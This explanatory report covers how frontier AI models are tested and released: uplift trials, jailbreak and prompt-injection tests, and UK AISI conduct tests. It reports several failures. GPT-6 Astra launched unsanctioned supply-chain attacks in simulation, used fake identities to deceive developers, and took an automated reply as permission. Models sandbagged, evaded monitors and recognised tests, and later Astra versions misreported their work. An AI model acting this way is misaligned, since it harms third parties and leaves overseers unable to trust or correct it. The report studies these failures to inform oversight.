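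Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in the laboratory. They randomly divided the novices into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet, then gave them tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%).

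The trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole job, but this is limited reassurance because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, so the trial might have missed a near doubling of the success rate. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance.

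The models date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The method is too slow for deciding whether a particular new model should launch, because this trial's laboratory work alone lasted from June to August 2025, far longer than a 30-day review. It is best used to check whether the quicker question-based tests predict anything about real laboratory work.

### Safeguards: how hard they are to break

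To measure safeguards, testers leave them on and try to get past them. A method that works is called a jailbreak. Testers measure how much skill and time a jailbreak takes to find and whether it works for many harmful requests or only one. They also check whether the answers are still useful, since a jailbroken model sometimes produces confused instructions. Finally, they look at how fast the developer can fix the weakness.

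Testers usually have to get past several layers of safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals and classifiers with later detection of abuse. A jailbreak that works on the model alone may still fail against the product, so a result means little unless the testers say which layers were on.

In February 2026 UK AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many requests) against even the best-defended systems. The finding means that no developer should treat a safeguard as unbreakable, though not that anyone can carry out the attack.

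A model can score highly on a security test and still be vulnerable to repeated attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of one set of automated attacks, which used instructions hidden in a document or web page to try to take over the model. If attempts were independent and each had a 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 330 tries, which software can make quickly. OpenAI allows for this in another test, where a model passes only if it resists every attack in a series, and reports how the result changes as the series gets longer.

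### Conduct: what a model does without permission

A conduct test measures what a model does when it has not been told to cause harm, and perhaps when it has been told not to.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release, after several incidents in which AI agents had attacked real systems during cyber evaluations (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The testers told Astra to complete a cyber evaluation. A tool called Petri used other language models to simulate everything Astra interacted with, including computers, the internet and people, so its commands produced realistic replies without reaching anything real. The testers then counted the runs in which Astra attacked something outside the scope of its task.

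In a supply-chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

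The testers also rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

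OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI calls the new model better aligned. The two results may both be right. OpenAI simulated everyday programming work, whereas UK AISI set a hacking exercise and switched off the classifiers meant to block attacks. And because the 29.2% figure counts completed attacks, it partly reflects skill, since a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. Even so, a regulator who had read only OpenAI's figures would have missed a serious problem, which is a strong argument for outside testing as well.

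### Why a good result may mislead

A model may fail a dangerous task because testers didn't draw out its full ability, a process they call "elicitation". Mythos Preview was still improving when its attempts on "The Last Ones" reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expects it would have done better with more. The institute has since found that raising such limits changes which tasks models can solve and how fast frontier models appear to improve. Better software around a model, or a human to guide it, may also improve its performance.

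UK AISI puts more resources into testing and tries to use them carefully. It has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a tool called optstop, which keeps running a test while the result is uncertain and stops once it is stable. It also presents its results as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. This is honest, but the person deciding on a release wants to know the most the model could do, which more testing can't fully establish. CAISI often tests models without safeguards, which also helps show what they are capable of.

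Some models recognise when they are being tested. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, the share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% during training. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would spoil a conduct test, or hide an ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI says the main limitation of its Astra result is that the model may have recognised the simulation. If Astra did recognise that the victims were imaginary, the 29.2% might overstate what it would do to real ones, but it might equally understate it if Astra behaved better because it was being tested.

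These signs are hard to hide. In an experiment published in April 2026, UK AISI put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sealed environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

UK AISI studies how a model's surroundings change its behaviour, and it reads transcripts of what the model did instead of relying on the score. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, which may make a model look more capable than it is and which the institute found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The institute also compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in an exercise where one team hid a model's abilities and another tried to find out. The problem is still unsolved, and Astra could underperform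 without detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI stresses that these were adversarial tests and that Astra otherwise breaks fewer safety and security restrictions than its predecessor. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test for hidden ability has to work on a model that is trying to hide it.

A test result can also go out of date without a new launch. Developers keep training their models, and users connect models to new tools or fine-tune open-weight ones. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose makers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. UK AISI responds to such changes by testing again, as it did with Mythos Preview, and CAISI's agreements provide for assessments after release. For an open-weight model, testing after release is too late, so testers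 would do better to try fine-tuning it themselves beforehand.

The last problem is that once every strong model passes a test, the test can't show which of them is more dangerous. After Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones", UK AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy, and it began building harder ones. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months on one of these, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that both models had broken in.

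Zero Energy was a much better test than its predecessor. An American security company helped build it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design, and nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A small sample is enough here, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about one time in twenty.

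Help Net Security lists several limitations of this result. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and one important Windows protection was disabled because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router misconfiguration also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so they skipped part of the test. UK AISI plans to correct this in the next version, which will test models from both outside and inside the network.

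## From test results to a decision to release, restrict or withhold

When UK AISI announced on 1 December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy in every run, OpenAI had been selling the model for two weeks. The institute had tested the model without the safeguards that customers get, so the result did not show whether the launch was a mistake.

A test score measures what a model did under test conditions. Anyone deciding on a release also has to judge how likely a real attacker is to get the same performance, how much damage would follow, what the attacker could already do with other tools, and what everyone else loses if the developer withholds the model. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about the release because one will accept more risk. A decision rule sets in advance how much risk is acceptable, or at least who bears the burden of proof.

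### Rules for deciding

Company policies mostly use a capability threshold. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before release. The developer can write this rule before it has a finished product and a launch date, and nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster. Companies at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 promised to publish such thresholds. Once a model crosses the threshold, however, someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

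A marginal-risk rule compares the risk after a release with the risk that already exists. If criminals can download an equally good hacking model elsewhere, releasing another adds little danger. This rule is sensible for a single release but can go wrong over a series. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, but after ten releases the total increase may be large.

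OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. In biology, it compares the help a model gives with what tools available in 2021 could provide, so later releases by rivals don't make a new model look harmless. But if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't rule it out, since a company can stay slightly more protective than a rival whose standards keep falling.

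A third approach weighs expected benefit against expected harm, which requires actual numbers. The calculation below shows how it works.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a claim, for example that criminals can't use the model to attack a hospital. It divides this into smaller claims that each need their own evidence: the model refuses such requests, monitors catch the users who get past the refusals, and only vetted customers get the strongest functions. A reviewer can then challenge the argument at its weakest point, which is harder to do with a set of test scores.

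The reviewer should look especially for a weakness that the safeguards share. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. If the same trick defeats all three, they fail together one time in ten.

### An illustrative calculation

Take an invented model whose release would bring benefits worth $2 billion, but could also contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. On an expected-value rule, release passes if:

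benefit > added probability of the disaster × cost of the disaster

The expected loss equals the benefit when release adds 2 percentage points to the chance of the disaster. If it adds 1 point, the expected loss is $1 billion and society comes out $1 billion ahead on average, but if it adds 3 points, the expected loss is $3 billion and society comes out $1 billion behind.

If the evidence is consistent with any value from 1% to 3% and the limit is 2%, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that must show its model is safe enough can't release it, because the evidence doesn't rule out values above 2%. If the government must instead show that the model is too dangerous, the developer can release it, since values below 2% are also possible.

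Better safeguards could settle the decision. If they halved the risk, the range would become 0.5% to 1.5%, and release would pass no matter who had the burden of proof. More testing might also help. Suppose 1% and 3% are equally likely. Releasing immediately would then be equally likely to gain or lose $1 billion, for an average of zero. With a perfect test, the developer would release only if the risk was 1%, for an average gain of $500 million. Delaying the launch for that test would be worthwhile if the delay cost less than $500 million. Real tests are less conclusive, so they are worth less.

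The break-even risk also differs for a developer that considers only its own finances. If it collected the full $2 billion but could pay at most $20 billion in damages before going bankrupt, it would break even at a risk of 10%, five times society's break-even level. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the company, however honest its staff are.

Nobody has reliable figures like these for a real frontier model. Even the 300 failed attempts needed to show that a success rate is below 1% would cover only one task in one simulation, and the chance of a disaster also depends on who wants to cause one. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

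### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's framework combines capability thresholds with something close to a safety case. Under it, OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, in hacking, and in AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. The framework covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the disaster in the example above would be too small to count.

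Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it could open a route with no ready precedent, such as helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones. A model rated High for biology or hacking needs safeguards against misuse before outside release, while one rated High for self-improvement needs only tighter security controls. Critical models need safeguards during development too, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what a Critical standard of protection would be.

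The process has several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and submit a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It uses the scores but also its overall judgement, and may ask for deeper study by experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that it works, and the risk that remains.
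4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing further, or changing the safeguards or the terms of release.
5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

At step 4 the group asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase the framework doesn't quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, says that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. This criticism is fair, because a rule that defines exactly when a model becomes dangerous can still leave the company free to decide when it is safe.

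### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy, first published in 2023, also required stronger protections for more capable models. It set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. In May 2025 the company launched Claude Opus 4 under the third level because it could not rule out that the model needed those protections.

Anthropic's policy originally included a pledge to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies more on published Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

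The argument for the change resembles the one for a marginal-risk rule. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the others will still build dangerous models, and the careful developer will have less influence over them. But competition is also the main reason a company would be tempted to skip a pause, so the new condition frees Anthropic from its promise when outsiders would most want the company to keep it.

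In practice, Anthropic has still held back when it chose to, as with Mythos Preview in April and the training delay in November.

### What outsiders check

Governments rely on developers' safety frameworks. California requires large developers to publish them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code of practice. It includes a section on deciding which systemic risks are acceptable, a step the EU code expects companies to take.

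Outsiders check some of the evidence. The table of contents of OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra lists alignment evaluations by UK AISI and by Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, and a UK AISI evaluation of how well people can monitor the model. Such testing is optional under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The company arranges outside tests of capability if it thinks a release warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". It may also summarise or redact what it publishes.

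Outsiders have much less say over how a company applies its rules. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

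The critics' reading is closer to the literal text, because the list of required safeguards does not make long-range autonomy a condition. The description of the risk beside that list does mention it, which gives OpenAI some support. No outside body was responsible for settling the dispute, and OpenAI's interpretation prevailed.

It can be hard even to find out who does the work inside a company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team remained. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If he succeeded, OpenAI would need outsiders to check each new model's safety before release,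 which its own framework doesn't require.

### Between yes and no

A developer that doubts a model is safe enough for everyone may still release it to some people or without some functions. In a staged release, trusted partners get access first. OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview and promised in its report on the model to keep testing with partners as it worked towards broader availability. Partners find faults that the developer missed, and those who defend computer networks can use the model to repair weaknesses before attackers get access to it.

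A preview is poor at revealing rare misuse, so finding none is weak evidence that there will be none after a public launch. If one customer in 10,000 wanted to build a weapon, a preview with 1,000 ordinary customers would have less than a 10% chance of including such a person, and vetting customers should lower that chance further.

The developer can also disable the riskiest functions for most users or open them only to people who pass an identity check. The Preparedness Framework calls this kind of safeguard "trust-based access", because it depends on the claim that the people admitted won't cause severe harm. An identity check makes abuse easier to trace, but it doesn't prove that a user has good intentions, and criminals can steal a legitimate customer's account. Delay is the simplest measure and gives the developer time to test or repair the model. The developer needs to set a condition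 for ending the delay, because otherwise commercial pressure will determine when the model is released.

All these measures work best while the developer runs the model on its own servers. The developer can't recall an open-weight model, and anyone who downloads one can train away its refusals and run it without a monitor.

Altman gave this as a reason for delaying an OpenAI open-weight model in July 2025. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, the next month, after its researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They found that the copy still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High thresholds. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case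 Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, also compared the copy with other open models and concluded that it did not substantially advance what was available. OpenAI could not reverse the release, whereas a developer with a hosted model in the illustrative calculation could start with a few customers and withdraw the model if the evidence moved towards 3%.

### GPT-6 Astra: rated Critical and released

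OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after the first warning. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it tightened its controls without waiting for proof.

OpenAI was also dealing with the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but the attack showed that a model could do damage before release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run. The company also began monitoring all internal use of Astra with tools. If staff can't conclusively dismiss a highest-priority alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause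 the activity. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of these flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it built one attack that took effect when a browser opened a file and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system.

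The framework's instruction to halt development was now relevant. OpenAI had paused part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August, then set out what a Critical model needs in the post that confirmed the rating. Safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. These aims are reasonable, but neither has a pass mark, so an outsider can't tell from them whether Astra passed.

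OpenAI published evidence that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to stop the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI also made the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seemed risky.

The company also planted tempting shortcuts in very hard hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. UK AISI saw supply-chain attacks in its own simulation, which is a reason to be cautious about Astra's result.

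OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk and launched Astra on 3 September. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, but OpenAI planned to follow this with a wider programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. When this happens in ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action, but for a developer using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task ends.

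Monitoring was the weakest part of the case. It relies partly on the model's reasoning trace, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. The monitors therefore offer the least protection against a model that is trying to avoid them, which is when OpenAI would need them most. Restricting the hacking functions was a more convincing safeguard because it doesn't depend on the trace being accurate.

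### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on hard tasks but more deceptive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tried to use external tools even when that could create safety risks.

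Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Jain also said that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. Persistence may be part of that trade-off here, because a model that keeps trying after an obstacle has more chances to exceed its instructions.

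OpenAI's stated reasons were about the model's behavior, whereas the thresholds in its framework are based on ability. It had released GPT-6 Astra with the highest rating for hacking, then withheld a successor that behaved worse. This makes sense, because access limits can keep a hacking tool away from criminals but do little for an honest customer whose assistant exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The cancellation also hurt OpenAI commercially, coming just before its developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training.

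### GPT-6.2 Astra: released with tighter limits

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

Both models are rated Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts on recent V8 and Chrome flaws, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system. Neither model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges or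 broke into a fully protected target.

OpenAI responded with stricter default limits on risky cybersecurity requests. It conceded that these limits hinder some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Customers therefore got models that are more capable at hacking but help them less with it, an example of a middle option between full release and withholding.

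GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for self-improvement. Before using it more widely inside the company, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, isolated its own research systems better, and built a central system called Control Room that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

In early tests, both new models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising evaluations and was better at evading monitors in some tests. OpenAI found both models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but the blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that equal scores mean OpenAI is falling behind, because he expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The rise in test awareness makes his worry reasonable, but it doesn't establish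 that the model behaved better because it noticed the tests.

Both models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI says it is investigating why. Seven weeks earlier, it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting to users. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have had a milder form of the problem. But Jain described the standard without giving a figure, so the public can't tell whether the model met it or OpenAI lowered it.

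## United States executive orders, 2023 to 2026

An executive order is a signed instruction from the president to the executive branch. In 2023, Joe Biden used one to make developers report on their most powerful models. In June 2026, Donald Trump used another to invite developers to hand such models to the government early. Neither order let the government block a launch, and no president could have created a federal permit requirement by executive order alone. OpenAI did not need a federal permit for any of its decisions about its Astra models.

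### What an executive order can do

A president can use an executive order to set agencies' priorities, give them tasks and deadlines, and tell them how to use their discretion. The agencies must comply if the order is lawful. Private companies must comply only if an existing law gives the government power over them.

Executive Order 14434 is a fair example of what a president can do alone. In it, Trump changed the government's term for AI to "Super Intelligence" but did not change the law. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reports that, under the Marine Corps' guidance on the change, the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI.

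A president normally needs authority from Congress to bind companies. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he couldn't, because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. In a concurring opinion that courts still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

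No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. An order that told every developer to apply for a licence would therefore have little legal basis, and a court would probably strike it down. A president can come closer to requiring a licence by telling an agency to use a licensing power it already holds for another purpose. For instance, the Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology, and in June 2026 it used that power to restrict AI models. The government can also write safety conditions into its own contracts, though a company can avoid them by not selling to the government.

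In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has since argued that a president has no authority to eliminate those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, whereas repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses of Congress.

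### The reporting duty of 2023

Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law best known for letting the government put its own orders ahead of other customers'. Section 705 of the act also lets the government demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends over a hundred million dollars on a training run, but executives would take the possibility of prison seriously.

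The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Under the proposal, each developer would tell the department every quarter whether it had carried out a training run above the compute threshold or planned one within six months. The department would then send detailed questions, and the developer would have 30 days to answer. Some questions would concern red-teaming. The executive order defines this as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers.

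This arrangement gave the government information but no control over the launch. The order set no minimum score for a model and no waiting period between the report and the release. With quarterly reports, the department would usually have known about a large training run in advance, but the last test results could have arrived after customers had the model.

Biden's stated policy went further than the duty his order placed on developers. The order's first principle calls for ways to test AI systems and reduce their risks "before they are put to use", and the White House promised in its publicity that the measures would make AI safe before companies released it. The principle guided federal agencies but did not require any developer to hold back a model.

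Lawyers disagreed about whether the Defense Production Act could support even a reporting requirement. Critics argued that Congress had passed the act to secure supplies for national defence, and that requiring regular reports from software companies amounted to regulating them. Defenders answered that the Commerce Department had long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to the military. The defenders had the better argument on reporting, because section 705 covers gathering information and a model that helps with cyberattacks or weapons plainly bears on defence, but the section would have been a poor basis for requiring a licence. No court decided the question before the order was revoked.

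The order was even less strict about open-weight models. It asked the Commerce Department for advice, and in July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency recommended monitoring the risks they pose but not yet restricting the models.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, according to Fudan University's chronology of American AI policy. The order had lasted less than fifteen months. The reporting duty ended with it because the Commerce Department had not finalized its proposed rule. The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 survived because the companies had entered them voluntarily.

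### The draft of May 2026

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the White House saw AI as a race, mainly with China, and believed that the United States would win if the government left companies alone. The administration set out this thinking at length in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

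The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview made that position harder to defend. By May 2026 the White House had drafted an order that would give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days, though some in the industry reportedly wanted 14. Trump called off the signing on 21 May. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, in a digest relayed by Newsroom America, attributed the delay to worries that the order would weaken America's lead over China and to objections from parts of the industry and the administration.

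OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days apart, so a full 90-day review of the first would have taken longer than the gap between them. But 14 days is short for serious testing, as the long runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy network show.

Accounts of the draft sometimes differ on whether review was mandatory, but contemporary reports clearly indicate that it was voluntary. The digest describes a voluntary process for federal review, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the time for voluntary review fell from 90 days in the earlier version to 30 in the signed one. Both descriptions are second-hand, and a draft can put pressure on companies without imposing a formal duty. Still, they suggest that the industry won a shorter review rather than a change from compulsory to voluntary review.

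### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the new order on 2 June. Much of it concerns defence against hackers, which explains the unusual design of the release provisions. Section 2 gives the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 30 days to help public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Federal Register text mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury must also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute fixes. The plan was to let defenders use a powerful hacking model before attackers had a similar one.

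Section 3 tells the agencies to build the release framework. Its subsection (b) has three parts.

Under clause 3(b)(i), the process starts when a developer asks whether a model under development is covered, but no rule requires developers to ask.

Under section 3(b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The deadline is the release to partners, which usually comes before the public release. Many news reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, describe this as access before public release, which is true in most cases but misstates the deadline.

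Mythos Preview came out before the order, but it shows the difference between a window before partner release and one before public release. If the order had applied, the 30-day window before the partner release on 7 April would have opened on 8 March, when Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for less than two weeks. A window before public release would not have opened, because Anthropic had no plans to release the model publicly.

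The partner date is better for security. Fifty organisations can leak a model's findings or lose control of an account, and a government that waited for the public launch would act only after that risk began. But if a developer skips the partner stage and launches to everyone at once, the clause gives no date from which to count back, although the agencies may have settled this in the framework.

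The order allows "up to" thirty days of access, so a developer could offer a week and still comply. The clause does not require the agencies to reach a verdict by the end of the period, or the developer to fix any problems they find. The government's access comes with conditions that protect the company, including confidentiality, limits on use, and precautions against theft by insiders. These conditions are reasonable for a product worth billions, but they also make the public less likely to hear about a bad result.

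Under section 3(b)(iii) of the order, developers can work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. The order does not specify who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer presumably does, but a company that needs federal contracts or export permission may be reluctant to overrule the government.

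Joint selection could be valuable because federal agencies may know which water company or hospital network is most exposed, while a developer may prefer its best customers. The provision also gives the White House influence over who gets a commercially valuable head start. The White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI for a time, which shows how that influence could work against outside testing.

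Under section 3(c), the provision that the industry wanted most, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the government can't use the framework to approve or block a launch.

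The clause only stops officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power. They can still use powers they have from other sources, and section 5(a) expressly preserves the authority that agencies hold by law. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export-control law without contradicting the order. Under section 5(c), a usual provision in such orders, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court, so a developer that believed officials had made the voluntary review compulsory would need another legal ground to sue.

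Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described what emerged as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. His description is consistent with clause 3(c). The order created no licence, but a company that expects officials to use other powers against it has a strong reason to ask their opinion first. Such a company mainly lacks a published procedure. Under a real licensing law, it would at least know what to submit, when to expect an answer and how to appeal.

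### The August framework

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework before the White House declared it final on 3 August. Only the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, so the administration could publish the rest without declassifying anything. Its decision not to do so hurts smaller developers most, because three of their largest competitors have read at least a draft.

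CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework. It does not appear to have done so since.

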